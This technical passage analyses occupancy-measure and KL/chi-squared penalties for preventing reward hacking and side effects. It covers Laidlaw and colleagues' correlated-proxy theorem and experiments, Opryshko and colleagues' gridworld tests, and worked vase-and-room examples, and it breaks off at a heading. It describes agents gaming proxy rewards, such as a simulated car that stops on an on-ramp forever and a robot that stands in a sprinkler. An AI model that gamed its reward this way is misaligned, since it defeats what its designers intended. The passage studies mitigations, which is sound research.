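Miret and colleagues penalized an agent for choosing different actions from a safe agent. A designer can instead compare the occupancy measures of the agent's policy and the baseline policy, and penalize the agent for spending its time differently. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) proposed a penalty of this kind based on the chi-squared divergence. This penalty is already an f-divergence, and it depends on both which states the agent reaches and what it does there.

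The penalty is meant to prevent reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward by doing something its designer didn't want. It is meant to cover side effects and other results of a badly specified reward.

### A proxy that works until the agent optimizes it

Designers can rarely write down the true reward, so they train the agent on a proxy. Laidlaw and colleagues argue that a designer picks a proxy because it tracks the true reward in the behaviour the designer has in mind. They therefore call a reward function an r-correlated proxy if its correlation with the true reward is r > 0 over the state-action pairs that the baseline policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimized for the proxy earns less true reward than the baseline policy.

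One of their examples is a simulation of cars joining a highway, where the true reward is for short commutes and the proxy is average speed. When people drive normally, faster traffic means shorter commutes. But a trained car can raise the average speed by stopping on the on-ramp forever. Highway traffic then never has to slow down for merging cars, but the cars stuck on the ramp never arrive.

Under this definition, the two rewards can differ by any amount in states that the baseline policy never visits.

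### The theorem behind the penalty

Let μ be the occupancy measure of the agent's policy and μ₀ that of the baseline policy. Let G be the agent's improvement over the baseline in average true reward, divided by the standard deviation of the true reward under μ₀. Let G̃ be the same quantity for the proxy, whose standard deviation under μ₀ is σ̃. If the agent visits only state-action pairs that the baseline policy also visits, then

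G ≥ (1/r) · [G̃ − √((1 − r²) · χ²(μ ‖ μ₀))]

To prove this, let z be the true reward and z̃ the proxy, each measured in standard deviations from its baseline average. Under the baseline policy, z̃ − r·z has average zero and variance 1 − r². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, moving from μ₀ to μ changes the average of any quantity by at most its baseline standard deviation times √χ². So G̃ − r·G is at most √((1 − r²) · χ²), and rearranging gives the theorem.

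For example, suppose r is 0.8 and χ² is 0.25. The square root in the theorem is then 0.6 · 0.5 = 0.3. If the agent raises the average proxy reward by 0.4 standard deviations, the true reward must have risen by at least (0.4 − 0.3)/0.8 = 0.125 standard deviations.

The theorem leads to the objective

average proxy reward − β · √χ²(μ ‖ μ₀), with β = σ̃ · √(1 − r²)

None of the impact penalties above has a formula like this for its weight. Chi-squared has no units, so β is measured in units of reward, and the β required falls as the proxy gets better. The designer doesn't know r exactly, but can sometimes bound it. If a learned reward's mean squared error under the baseline policy is at most a tenth of the true reward's variance, r is at least 0.9, and a β of 0.44σ̃ is enough.

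An agent that maximizes this objective exactly can't do worse than the baseline policy, since it can always copy the baseline, but it may not do better. For every r between 0 and 1, Laidlaw and colleagues construct a problem where some policy improves both rewards but the theorem's lower bound is never positive. If every improvement requires doing something the baseline never does, the divergence is infinite and the agent can't improve.

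### Similar actions, different outcomes

Language-model training usually penalizes differences in actions, which are much easier to calculate. But two policies with similar action probabilities can end up in very different states. Let α be the total variation between their action probabilities, averaged over the states that one of them visits. Sun, Gordon and colleagues (2018), in *Dual Policy Iteration*, proved that the differences between their state occupancies, added up over all states, come to at most

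2α/(1 − γ)

This sum is at most 2, the value for two policies that visit no states in common. With α = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the bound is exactly 2, so it rules nothing out. A γ of 0.99 gives the agent an effective horizon of about 100 steps, and at each step a 1% difference in actions can send it to a state the other policy never visits.

Suppose a robot works at the top of a staircase that it can't climb. The baseline policy never steps over the edge, while the trained policy does with probability 0.01 at each time step. With γ = 0.99, the trained robot spends 49.75% of its discounted time at the bottom, so the sum of the differences is 0.995. The two policies act alike at the bottom, so α averages about 0.005 over the trained robot's states, which gives a bound of 1.005. The bound is almost exact here, but it can be far too high where agents recover easily from a wrong action.

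Laidlaw and colleagues use a similar construction to prove that no f-divergence between action distributions, averaged over time, can provide a guarantee like theirs. In the staircase example, suppose the baseline robot steps over the edge with probability 0.01 and the trained robot with probability 0.02. The share of time at the bottom rises from 50% to 66%, but the average KL divergence between their actions is only 0.0013 nats per step. The proxy reward is higher at the bottom and the true reward is higher at the top, while other states, where the two rewards agree, keep the correlation between them positive. If γ approaches 1 and the two probabilities shrink in proportion to 1 − γ, the average KL divergence goes to zero, but about a sixth of the robot's time still shifts to the bottom.

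This result depends on averaging over time. If the designer adds up the discounted KL penalties instead, the total for the staircase is 0.13 nats, and it stays near that value as γ approaches 1. The total is also an upper bound on the KL divergence between the occupancy measures, which is 0.06 nats for the staircase. An occupancy measure is the distribution of the last state-action pair in a run that ends with probability 1 − γ after each step. By the chain rule for KL, the discounted total equals the divergence between whole runs, and looking only at the last pair can't increase that divergence. So a small KL budget for a whole run keeps the agent's states close to the baseline's, but the same budget for each step may not.

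For language models that write a single response, the two approaches are equivalent. If each token is an action and the state is the text so far, only one sequence of actions leads to each state. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that the discounted total of the action KL then equals the KL divergence between occupancy measures. They expect the two divergences to differ when language models hold longer conversations or use tools, because the state then also depends on the environment's responses.

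### Why chi-squared

KL divergence can be small even when the agent visits a state far more often than the baseline policy does. Suppose the baseline policy spends a millionth of its time in some state, and the agent spends 1%. The KL divergence is about 0.08 nats, while the chi-squared divergence is about 100 and its square root is about 10. A proxy can be badly wrong in such a rare state without much effect on its correlation with the true reward, so the agent may find a very large proxy reward there, and the KL penalty for collecting it would be small.

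### Estimating the penalty in training

In a large environment, nobody can calculate the occupancy measures exactly. Laidlaw and colleagues estimate the ratio μ/μ₀ instead, repeating four steps throughout training:

1. They run both policies and record the state-action pairs each one visits.
2. They train a second network, the discriminator, to tell which policy a pair came from. With perfect training, its output d is the logarithm of μ/μ₀.
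3. They average eᵈ − 1 over the agent's pairs, which estimates chi-squared.
4. They subtract (β/√χ²) · eᵈ from the proxy reward for each pair and update the agent's policy with PPO.

The discriminator's output was close to the exact log-ratio of the state occupancies in a test where the researchers could calculate it. But eᵈ can be enormous in states that the baseline policy rarely visits, so they cap the penalty and leave the top and bottom 1% of values out of the average. Training failed without the cap. The cap can weaken the penalty in the states where the theorem makes it largest, so the theorem's guarantee doesn't automatically apply to a trained agent.

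### Results in five environments

Besides the traffic simulation, Laidlaw and colleagues tested four environments:

- In a pandemic simulation, the agent sets the level of lockdown, and the proxy leaves out the political cost of some decisions.
- In a simulation of patients with type 1 diabetes, the agent gives insulin. The true reward measures the patient's health, while the proxy puts the cost of insulin first.
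- A language model trains on the scores of a small reward model, and a much larger reward model stands in for the true reward.
- In a gridworld, a robot waters tomatoes. If it stands in a sprinkler, all the tomatoes look watered, and it earns proxy reward without watering any.

The baseline policies did these tasks adequately. In the traffic, pandemic and glucose environments, the baselines imitated existing controllers or strategies. In the tomato environment, the baseline was a policy trained on the true reward and then modified to take a random action 10% of the time.

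The table gives the median true reward over five runs with each penalty's best coefficient. Higher is better. Traffic and glucose scores are in thousands, and the occupancy columns compare state-action pairs.

| | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | Language model | Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| No penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
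| Action KL | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
| Action chi-squared | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 | 6.24 |
| Occupancy KL | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | same as action | 7.32 |
| Occupancy chi-squared | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | same as action | 9.17 |
| Trained on the true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | not tested | 8.54 |

(For the tomatoes, the paper's summary gives 6.86 for occupancy KL, but 7.32 is the best value in its full results.)

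Without a penalty, the agent did worse than the baseline policy in every environment. The occupancy penalties beat the action penalties in all four environments where the two differ, most clearly in the glucose simulation. There, a policy whose actions are close to the baseline's tends to give slightly less insulin each time to save money. These small differences add up until the patient's glucose is far outside the healthy range. Neither action penalty improved on the baseline at any coefficient tried, while the occupancy chi-squared penalty achieved 86% of the improvement from training on the true reward.

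In the pandemic simulation, it achieved only 11%. Comparing states alone worked better there, with scores of −10.24 for KL and −10.68 for chi-squared. But in traffic, the state-only version of chi-squared scored −2.18, barely above the baseline.

For the language model, the main advantage of chi-squared was reliability. Laidlaw and colleagues also had another model compare the trained model's responses with the baseline's. The trained model won between 52% and 54% of comparisons in every run with chi-squared, but its win rate ranged from 12% to 54% with KL because one run ended in reward hacking.

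They chose the best coefficients by looking at the true reward, which a designer wouldn't have. Still, the coefficients bear on whether one weight can serve for several tasks. The best β for occupancy chi-squared ranged from 0.00004 in traffic to 0.01 for glucose and tomatoes. Dividing each by σ̃, the spread of the proxy reward, gives 0.2 in three of the four environments and 0.02 in the pandemic simulation. This is closer agreement than in the SafeLife λ sweeps, although the grid of coefficients was coarse. In the pandemic simulation, a β of 0.2σ̃ gave almost no improvement over the baseline.

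The glucose results also show that the guarantee can fail in practice. By the theorem, when β equals σ̃, an exact maximizer does at least as well as the baseline for any r. The agent trained with this coefficient scored −113.3, while the baseline scored −72.6. The cap on the penalty was too high to explain this, so the likely causes are errors in the estimated ratio and imperfect training.

### Equally rare, equally penalized

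Like every f-divergence, the occupancy penalty depends only on probabilities. In the room with the vase, a policy that always takes the same route has a chi-squared divergence of 99 from the smoothed baseline policy, whichever route it takes. In the glucose simulation, the penalty works because the baseline controller rarely lets glucose reach dangerous levels. A harmless level that was just as rare would incur the same penalty. The penalty can also favour undoing a rescue, as the example of the vase on the conveyor belt showed for occupancy measures.

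A chi-squared budget does limit impact, however. The inequality in the theorem's proof applies to any quantity that depends on the state and action, including a fixed impact penalty. If chi-squared is at most 0.25, the average impact penalty can exceed its baseline value by at most half its baseline standard deviation. For example, if the vase is broken 1% of the time under the baseline policy, the standard deviation is about 0.1, so the vase can be broken at most 6% of the time under the agent's policy. A small impact penalty doesn't guarantee a small chi-squared, since an agent that always moves the pebble can have a tiny impact penalty and a huge chi-squared.

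### Fixed prices and rising prices

The two kinds of penalty also treat randomization differently, as the parking robot showed. Suppose an impact penalty assigns a fixed cost c(s, a) to each state-action pair. The agent's average reward after the penalty is

Σ μ(s, a) · [r(s, a) − λ · c(s, a)]

which is linear in the occupancy measure μ. An objective like this always has a deterministic optimum. To see why, take a policy that randomizes between two actions in one state. Its occupancy measure is a weighted average of the occupancy measures of two other policies, each of which always takes one of those actions there. Its score is therefore the same weighted average of their scores, so at least one of the two does as well or better. Repeating this for every state removes all the randomness without lowering the score.

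An f-divergence is convex in μ, so the divergence of a mixture is never more than the average of the divergences, and is often less. The agent can therefore gain by mixing. Suppose the delivery robot earns 1 for parking in bay A and nothing for bay B, and the baseline policy chooses each with probability 0.5. The best policy chooses A with probability 0.88 when the KL coefficient is 0.5, 0.73 when it is 1, and 0.62 when it is 2. The probability never reaches 1, because the slope of the KL penalty grows without limit as the probability of B approaches 0. A KL-penalized agent therefore keeps some probability on every option the baseline policy uses, including harmful ones.

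With a fixed impact penalty of 0.5 for parking in A, the robot always parks in A if λ is below 2 and always parks in B if λ is above 2. Raising λ past 2 therefore changes the policy abruptly, while raising the KL coefficient changes it gradually.

The square root in Laidlaw and colleagues' penalty makes it partly resemble a fixed penalty for leaving the baseline. If the agent moves twice as far from the baseline in the same direction, both √χ² and the gain in reward double. So if moving in some direction increases reward by more than the penalty, the agent does best to keep going until some option's probability reaches zero. With two bays, the robot always parks in A if β is below 0.5, and copies the baseline if β is above 0.5. With three bays, the best policy can still be random. For example, if the baseline uses all three equally, their rewards are 1, 0.9 and 0, and β is 0.4, the robot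 parks in the first bay 53% of the time, the second 47%, and never the third.

During training, the amount subtracted from the reward for a state-action pair is proportional to μ/μ₀, so, other things equal, the more time the agent spends there, the larger the penalty for each visit. A fixed impact penalty, by contrast, is the same for every visit.

### When no coefficient works

A penalty for leaving a safe policy may also prevent the improvements a designer wants. Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, tested how often this happens. For each of four gridworlds, they trained three policies:

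- a safe policy, trained in a version of the world where the hack was impossible
- a hacking policy, trained on the observed reward
- an intended policy, trained on the true reward

They then asked whether any positive β would give the intended policy a higher score than both the safe policy and the hacking policy, where a policy's score is its observed reward minus β times its divergence from the safe policy. β must be small enough for the intended policy to beat the safe one, and large enough for it to beat the hacking one. For example, suppose the safe policy earns an observed reward of 10, the intended policy 14 and the hacking policy 30. If the intended policy's divergence is 2 and the hacking policy's is 12, any β between 1.6 and 2 works. If the hacking policy's divergence is only 4, β would have to be both below 2 and above 8, so no β works.

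In Box Moving, the agent should push a box upwards, but can earn a spurious bonus in a way that pushes it down. In Absent Supervisor, taking a forbidden shortcut reduces the agent's observed reward only when a supervisor is present, which is half the time. In Tomato Watering, a bucket makes all the tomatoes look watered. In Rocks and Diamonds, a switch changes the observed reward for a rock from −1 to +10, although the designer still wants diamonds.

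The policies had to be somewhat random, so Opryshko and colleagues tried two ways of randomizing them. One gave actions with higher estimated values higher probabilities, and the other took a random action 5% of the time. The table shows the share of ten training runs in which at least one coefficient worked.

| Randomization | Divergence | Box Moving | Absent Supervisor | Tomato Watering | Rocks and Diamonds |
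|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| By estimated value | √χ² | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| By estimated value | KL | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 5% random actions | √χ² | 60% | 40% | 30% | 0% |
| 5% random actions | KL | 40% | 50% | 0% | 0% |

Where some coefficient worked in several runs, the one that worked may have differed between runs. Changing the randomization method also moved the Box Moving result from 0% to 60% and the Absent Supervisor result from 100% to 40%.

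The test ranks three fixed policies but doesn't train an agent with the penalty. A trained agent could settle on a fourth policy, better than the safe one but worse than the intended one. Laidlaw and colleagues' theorem guarantees only performance at least as good as the baseline's, so these results don't contradict it, but they suggest that the penalty often can't recover the best policy when a hack earns a very high proxy reward or is close to the safe policy.

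Opryshko and colleagues propose an alternative in which the agent predicts how learning from each new experience would change its policy, and rejects the experience if it currently estimates that the resulting policy would be worse. In the same gridworlds, this agent did about as well as one trained on the true reward. The method doesn't need a safe policy to stay close to, but it does need initial data without any hacking. For the tomato gridworld, it also needed a world model whose predictions the bucket couldn't distort.

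The two tomato experiments seem to conflict, because Laidlaw and colleagues' penalty did very well in theirs. But their baseline was a policy trained on the true reward and then made slightly random, so it already behaved correctly most of the time. Opryshko and colleagues' safe policy was trained only in an environment without the bucket. An occupancy penalty appears to work best when the baseline already visits the states the designer wants and only needs to visit them more often.

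## Trying to convert an impact weight into a KL budget

The room with the vase is small enough that we can work out what an agent does at every impact weight λ. Under attainable utility preservation, the pebble route has a penalty of 0.02 and the vase route a penalty of 0.4, so the pebble route scores 0.9 − 0.02λ, the vase route scores 1 − 0.4λ, and doing nothing scores 0.

The vase route scores highest when λ is below 0.1/0.38 ≈ 0.26. Between 0.26 and 45, the agent takes the pebble route, as most people would want, and above 45 it does nothing. Dividing the penalties by SCALE would lower both thresholds by the same factor.

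The upper limit is 171 times the lower one, so the useful range of λ in this room is wide. Even so, a designer who lowers λ in fixed steps may skip over it, as Lindner and colleagues warn. If the designer starts at 100 and lowers λ by 50 each time, the agent does nothing at λ = 50 and breaks the vase at λ = 0. A designer who halved λ each time would try 25 after 50, and the agent would take the pebble route.

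Now replace the impact penalty with a KL penalty measured from the smoothed baseline policy, which does nothing 98% of the time and takes each route 1% of the time. The best policy has a closed form, by the same algebra as for Todorov's controller:

π(a) = π₀(a) · exp(r(a)/β) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The table gives this policy for several values of β.

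| β | Do nothing | Pebble route | Vase route | KL from the baseline | Expected impact penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 2.4% | 2.6% | 0.017 nats | 0.011 |
| 0.5 | 88% | 5.4% | 6.6% | 0.12 nats | 0.028 |
| 0.2 | 29% | 27% | 44% | 2.2 nats | 0.18 |
| 0.1 | 0.3% | 27% | 73% | 4.0 nats | 0.30 |
| 0.05 | almost 0% | 12% | 88% | 4.2 nats | 0.35 |

As β falls, the agent moves from mostly doing nothing to mostly breaking the vase. The probability of the pebble route peaks at about 31%, near β = 0.15. The vase route is exp(0.1/β) times as likely as the pebble route, so it is the more likely of the two at every β.

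### Swapping the routes

No other f-divergence makes the optimal policy favor the pebble route either. Suppose a policy takes the pebble route with probability x and the vase route with a smaller probability y. The baseline gives both routes a probability of 0.01, so swapping x and y only reorders two terms in the sum that defines the divergence, and the total stays the same. The swap raises the expected reward by 0.1 · (x − y), because the vase route earns 0.1 more.

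The swapped policy therefore beats the original at every coefficient and meets every budget the original meets, so no coefficient or budget can make an optimal agent favour the pebble route. The argument applies to KL in either direction, chi-squared, total variation, and the square root of chi-squared, which Laidlaw and colleagues use.

Changing how the agent stays near the baseline doesn't help if the baseline stays the same. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) analyses "best of n", which draws n responses from the reference model and keeps the one with the highest reward. In the room, best of 50 breaks the vase 39% of the time and takes the pebble route 24%, at a KL divergence of 1.9 nats. When the 50 draws include both routes, it always keeps the vase route.

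An impact penalty can fail in the same way if it doesn't distinguish harmful effects from harmless ones. Lindner and colleagues describe an AI that runs a chemical plant and is penalized for the mass of waste it releases, whether the reactions produce harmless oxygen or poison. A high λ keeps the plant idle, while a lower λ may allow it to release poison.

### The divergence of a policy is not its budget

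One way to convert λ into a KL budget is to train the agent and measure its KL divergence from the baseline. At λ = 1 the agent always takes the pebble route, and its divergence is ln 100 ≈ 4.6 nats. By this method, an impact weight of 1 would correspond to a budget of 4.6 nats.

But an agent with a budget of 4.6 nats and no impact penalty always breaks the vase. No policy in the room diverges from the smoothed baseline by more than that, so the budget rules nothing out. The impact-penalized agent also has a divergence of 4.6 nats at λ = 0.1, where it breaks the vase. At λ = 50, where it does nothing, its divergence is 0.02 nats. We can calculate a divergence for each λ, but we can't recover λ or the policy from the divergence.

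A KL budget does determine a policy, through the value of β it corresponds to. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* presents the budget and the penalty as two forms of the same problem. In the room example, setting a budget of 2.2 nats gives the same policy as setting β to 0.2, and that policy breaks the vase 44% of the time.

Even this pairing holds only for one set of rewards. If the rewards for both routes doubled, a β of 0.2 would give the policy that the table lists for 0.1, which has a divergence of 4.0 nats.

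### The budget that λ does match

Lindner and colleagues describe λ as a Lagrange multiplier, the penalty weight at which an agent penalized for impact behaves like one with a hard limit on it. The limit applies to the expected impact penalty, which for AUP is also the transport distance from doing nothing.

Suppose the agent maximizes its expected reward subject to an expected penalty of at most c. If c is below 0.02, it takes the pebble route as often as the limit allows and does nothing the rest of the time, so its expected reward rises by 0.9/0.02 = 45 per unit of c. If c is between 0.02 and 0.4, it mixes the pebble route with breaking the vase, and its expected reward rises by only 0.1/0.38 ≈ 0.26 per unit. Above 0.4, it always breaks the vase, and raising c further has no effect.

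These values are the two thresholds for λ. The correspondence is therefore a staircase:

| Impact weight λ | Matching limit on the expected penalty |
|---|---|
| Below 0.26 | 0.4 or more |
| 0.26 | Anything from 0.02 to 0.4 |
| Between 0.26 and 45 | 0.02 |
| 45 | Anything from 0 to 0.02 |
| Above 45 | 0 |

The flat parts make it hard to choose a weight that matches a limit between them. With a limit of 0.2, the best policy breaks the vase 47% of the time and otherwise takes the pebble route. The matching weight is 0.26, but at that weight the two routes score equally, so always breaking the vase is also optimal. As with the parking robot, a limit can give the agent a reason to randomize, but a fixed weight doesn't.

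Wachi, Tran and colleagues (2024), in *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization*, study a similar limit for language models. They maximize a reward for helpful answers, with the usual KL penalty, while requiring the expected safety score to stay above a threshold. They warn that replacing the threshold with a λ fixed in advance isn't always advisable, a mistake known as the scalarization fallacy. But they show that a suitable λ exists as long as some policy, such as one that refuses every risky request, scores strictly above the threshold.

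Their bound on λ also applies in the room, with doing nothing as the cautious policy. Under this bound, λ is at most the reward gained by using the whole allowance, divided by the margin the cautious policy leaves. For a limit of 0.02, the bound is 0.9/0.02 = 45, exactly the top of the useful range. For a limit of 0.2, the bound is 4.7, although the actual λ is 0.26.

### What a KL budget guarantees about impact

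A KL budget can't pick out the pebble route, but it does limit the damage. The room's penalties run from 0 to 0.4, so total variation and Pinsker's inequality limit the expected penalty just as they limit the probability of any event:

rise in expected impact ≤ 0.4 · TV ≤ 0.4 · √(KL/2)

Under the smoothed baseline policy, the expected impact is 0.0042. With a KL budget of 0.02 nats, it can rise by at most 0.04. The inequality is loose here, since it would allow the agent to break the vase 11% of the time, while the highest probability that fits in the budget is 3.6%.

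From 2 nats upwards the bound is uninformative, since √(2/2) = 1 and no probability can rise by more than 1. A 2-nat budget already lets the agent break the vase 58% of the time.

A budget small enough to protect the vase also stops most of the useful work. The best policy within 0.02 nats earns about 0.05, while always taking the pebble route would earn 0.9. That policy still breaks the vase slightly more often than it shifts the pebble (2.8% versus 2.5% of the time).

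But a low expected impact doesn't guarantee a low KL divergence from the baseline. An agent that always takes the pebble route has an expected impact of only 0.02, but its KL divergence grows without limit as the designer smooths the baseline less.

A very strict impact limit also restricts KL, because it stops the agent from acting, but only if the baseline is smoothed. With an expected impact of at most 0.001, the agent can act at most 5% of the time, and its divergence from the smoothed baseline is at most 0.05 nats. If the baseline instead gave each route a probability of one in a million, the same impact limit would allow about 0.5 nats.

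### Moving the baseline

The swapping argument depends on the baseline giving both routes the same probability. If the baseline took the vase route less often, a KL-penalized agent could prefer the pebble route. A designer can get such a baseline by using the impact penalty to adjust an ordinary one.

Suppose the agent has both penalties at once. Write c(a) for the impact penalty of action a. The objective for a single decision is

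Σ π(a) · [r(a) − λ · c(a)] − β · Σ π(a) · ln[π(a)/π₀(a)]

The impact term can move inside the logarithm, because λ · c(a) equals −β · ln exp(−λ · c(a)/β). The two penalties together then become

β · Σ π(a) · ln[π(a) / (π₀(a) · exp(−λ · c(a)/β))]

This would be a KL penalty if the expression under π(a) were a probability distribution. Its values add up to some number Z, which is at most 1, so we divide by Z:

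π_λ(a) = π₀(a) · exp(−λ · c(a)/β) / Z

The objective is now

E[r] − β · KL(π ‖ π_λ) + β · ln Z

In a single decision, the last term is the same for every policy and can be ignored, so an impact penalty plus a KL penalty is exactly a KL penalty from a different baseline, one that is less likely to do damage than the original. This new baseline keeps whatever the original contained, unlike the passive dynamics that Dvijotham and Todorov's method builds from costs alone. The equality holds for agents that randomize.

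With λ = 1 and β = 0.1, the factors are exp(−0.2) ≈ 0.82 for the pebble route and exp(−4) ≈ 0.018 for the vase route.

| | Do nothing | Pebble route | Vase route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original baseline | 98% | 1% | 1% |
| Reweighted baseline | 99.2% | 0.83% | 0.019% |
| Best policy from the original baseline | 0.3% | 27% | 73% |
| Best policy from the reweighted baseline | 1.4% | 93% | 5.7% |

The two lower rows use the same coefficient, β = 0.1, and differ only in the baseline. The reweighted baseline hardly ever takes either route, but it takes the pebble route about 45 times as often as the vase route, which is enough to reverse the agent's preference.

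This policy also shows that a number of nats means little without its baseline. The policy is 4.65 nats from the reweighted baseline, and an agent with a budget of 4.65 nats from that baseline would choose it. The policy is 4.25 nats from the original baseline, but an agent with a budget of 4.25 nats from there would break the vase about 89% of the time.

The two weights now have separate jobs. The pebble route is more likely than the vase route whenever λ is above 0.26, the same threshold as before, whatever the value of β. The coefficient β sets how strongly the agent holds to the baseline. If β is above about 0.2, doing nothing is more likely than the pebble route at every λ, because the baseline does nothing so often. For the pebble route to be the most likely choice, λ has to be above 0.26 and

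0.02 · λ + 4.6 · β < 0.9

With β = 0.1, this allows any λ up to 22, about half the limit for the impact penalty alone.

Adding the KL term also makes the expected impact fall smoothly as λ rises, rather than in steps. At β = 0.1, it falls from 0.30 at λ = 0 to 0.21 at λ = 0.26 and 0.04 at λ = 1, passing through every value in between. The designer can therefore choose an impact limit and find a weight that meets it exactly, which wasn't possible with the impact penalty alone.

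Lindner and colleagues give λ a Bayesian interpretation, in which the regularizer contains prior knowledge and λ controls how far the result should move from that knowledge. The derivation suggests instead that the impact penalty and λ help determine the prior, through the ratio λ/β, while β alone determines how far the reward can move the agent away from it.

### The same result in language-model training

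Wachi and colleagues proved a result similar to this rewriting. In their theorem, the best policy under a safety threshold is a model already trained for reward, reweighted by exp(λ · g/β), where g is an answer's safety score. Setting g to minus the impact penalty gives the factor that reweights the baseline above.

Their result means that developers can train for reward first and then for safety, using a coefficient of β/λ in the second step. The opposite order gives the same policy. In the room, a designer who trained for low impact first would get the reweighted baseline as the intermediate model. Wachi and colleagues tried the two-step method on Alpaca-7B, a small language model, and report that the model became more helpful and less harmful than with an earlier method that trains on both scores at once. This is evidence that the reweighting is practical when a safety score exists, but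 weaker evidence about side effects, where nobody has a list of what to score.

They note that the theorem holds only for KL measured from the trained policy to the reference, because the proof needs exp(x + y) = exp(x) · exp(y). Chi-squared shows what goes wrong otherwise. We can complete the square to combine it with an impact penalty, which gives

β · Σ [π(a) − π₀(a) · (1 − λ · c(a)/(2β))]² / π₀(a)

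plus a constant. The reference point in the numerator has moved, but the old baseline is still in the denominator. With three or more actions, this isn't a chi-squared penalty from any baseline unless the impact penalty is the same for every action.

### More than one decision

In a longer task, Z depends on the state, because the baseline may be more likely to do damage in some states than in others. The term β · ln Z(s) is no longer the same for every policy, since the agent's actions affect which states it visits. The reweighting is still exact, but the designer has to add this term to the reward at every step.

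Suppose λ = 1, β = 0.1, and the agent first chooses between two rooms. In the first, the usual one, β · ln Z is −0.001. In the second, the baseline policy does nothing half the time and breaks a vase half the time, so Z is 0.5 + 0.5 · exp(−4) ≈ 0.51 and β · ln Z is −0.07. Entering the second room therefore adds about 0.07 to the agent's penalty, whatever it does next. If the designer reweights the baseline but leaves out β · ln Z, the agent no longer receives this extra penalty.

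The amount is the smallest total of the two penalties that the agent could incur in that room if it ignored the reward. The agent could break the vase as often as the baseline does, for an expected impact penalty of 0.2, or always do nothing, for a KL penalty of 0.1 · ln 2 ≈ 0.07. The best mixture of the two has only a slightly lower total penalty.

Without discounting, one could avoid the extra term by reweighting each entire run by a factor of exp(−λ · total impact/β). But in a random environment, the agent may be unable to produce the reweighted distribution. For example, if gusts of wind sometimes knock over a vase, the reweighted distribution contains fewer gusts as well as fewer careless actions, and the agent can't control the wind.

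### Removing the KL penalty

The original question was about an impact penalty with no KL penalty. We can approach that case by keeping λ at 1 and shrinking β. For each β, the table gives the penalty, measured from the reweighted baseline, for an agent that always takes one route.

| β | KL, vase route | β · KL, vase route | KL, pebble route | β · KL, pebble route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 8.6 nats | 0.86 | 4.8 nats | 0.48 |
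| 0.01 | 44.6 nats | 0.446 | 6.6 nats | 0.066 |
| 0.001 | 404.6 nats | 0.405 | 24.6 nats | 0.025 |

The products approach 0.4 and 0.02, the original impact penalties. The divergences grow without limit, because the baseline's probability of either route goes to zero. In the limit, the baseline always does nothing, every policy that acts has infinite divergence from it, and β is zero.

So the rewriting recovers the impact penalty only in the limit where β goes to zero and the KL divergence goes to infinity. At any positive β, the agent also has a KL penalty that the designer of a pure impact penalty did not ask for. A small β makes this extra penalty small, but a budget that allows the pebble route must then be very large, and its size depends on the exact value of β. The 24.6 nats in the last row would be about 205 nats at β = 0.0001.

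### Reward error as a common unit

λ and β have different units, but both produce penalties measured in reward. One way to compare these penalties is by how wrong the task reward could be before the agent's penalized score became too optimistic.

Suppose an agent has an impact penalty and a task reward that scores doing nothing correctly but overstates the value of each route by at most the route's penalty, λ · c. The agent takes a route only if its reward minus the penalty is at least 0, the score for doing nothing. The route's true value is then at least 0, so the agent does no worse than if it had done nothing. With λ = 1, the penalty protects against overstatements of up to 0.4 on the vase route and 0.02 on the pebble route. This gives some units to Turner and colleagues' loose reading of λ as a belief about misspecification.

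For KL, the idea has a published theory. Husain, Ciosek and Tomioka (2021) proved in *Regularized Policies are Reward Robust* that a policy that is best under a convex penalty is also best, without any penalty, for some other reward function. This other reward is the worst one an imagined opponent would choose if penalized for moving away from the stated reward. The form of the convex penalty determines how heavily the opponent is penalized.

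Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, worked out the changes the opponent would make. Under a KL penalty, it lowers the reward for each action by

β · ln[π(a)/π₀(a)]

which is the contribution of that action to the penalty. An agent certain to take one of the routes is covered for an error of β · ln(1/0.01). With β = 0.1, this is about 0.46 for the vase route and 0.46 for the pebble route.

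The KL penalty thus protects against roughly as much error as the impact penalty on the vase route, but 23 times as much on the pebble route. That would make sense if the designer distrusted rewards for unusual actions in general, but less sense if the designer were worried about broken vases.

### Which errors each penalty covers

The two penalties also differ in which combinations of errors they allow for. An impact penalty covers any mixture of overstatements, as long as each stays within its own limit. Brekelmans and colleagues showed that the errors under a KL penalty have to satisfy a joint condition in every state:

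Σ π₀(a) · exp(error(a)/β) ≤ 1

where a positive error means that the stated reward is too high. Within this set, the agent's true expected reward is at least its penalized score. The condition forces a balance, because if the reward overstates some actions, it must understate others.

For the room's KL-penalized agent with β = 0.1, the worst errors are 0.43 on the vase route, 0.33 on the pebble route and −0.57 on doing nothing. Subtracting them from the stated rewards gives 0.57 for all three actions. Brekelmans and colleagues prove that under the best KL-penalized policy, this subtraction always gives the same value for every action the policy uses. Once the opponent has chosen the errors, the agent has no reason to prefer one of these actions to another, so choosing among them at random doesn't lower its expected reward.

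Their experiments include a small grid where an agent earns 5 for picking up a pill and loses 1 for stepping into water. When the agent is next to the pill, the opponent lowers the reward for moving towards it and raises the reward for moving towards the water. An agent with a strong KL penalty is therefore hedging partly against the possibility that the water is better than its reward, which someone worried about side effects would rarely want.

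In the room, the likely error is one-sided, since the reward gives too little weight to the vase and is otherwise right. Any such error, however small, violates the joint condition. But the condition is sufficient for the guarantee, not necessary, so a particular policy may tolerate larger errors. The agent with β = 0.1 has a penalized score of 0.57, and its true expected reward stays above that until the error on the vase route passes 0.55.

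In longer tasks, the amount covered also depends on the future. For the best policy, Brekelmans and colleagues found that it equals the action's advantage, which is how much better the agent expects to do by taking this action than by following its policy from the same state. Two actions with the same immediate reward can therefore have different margins for error. A designer can't calculate these margins from β and the baseline without first solving the task.

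### Choosing the size of the error

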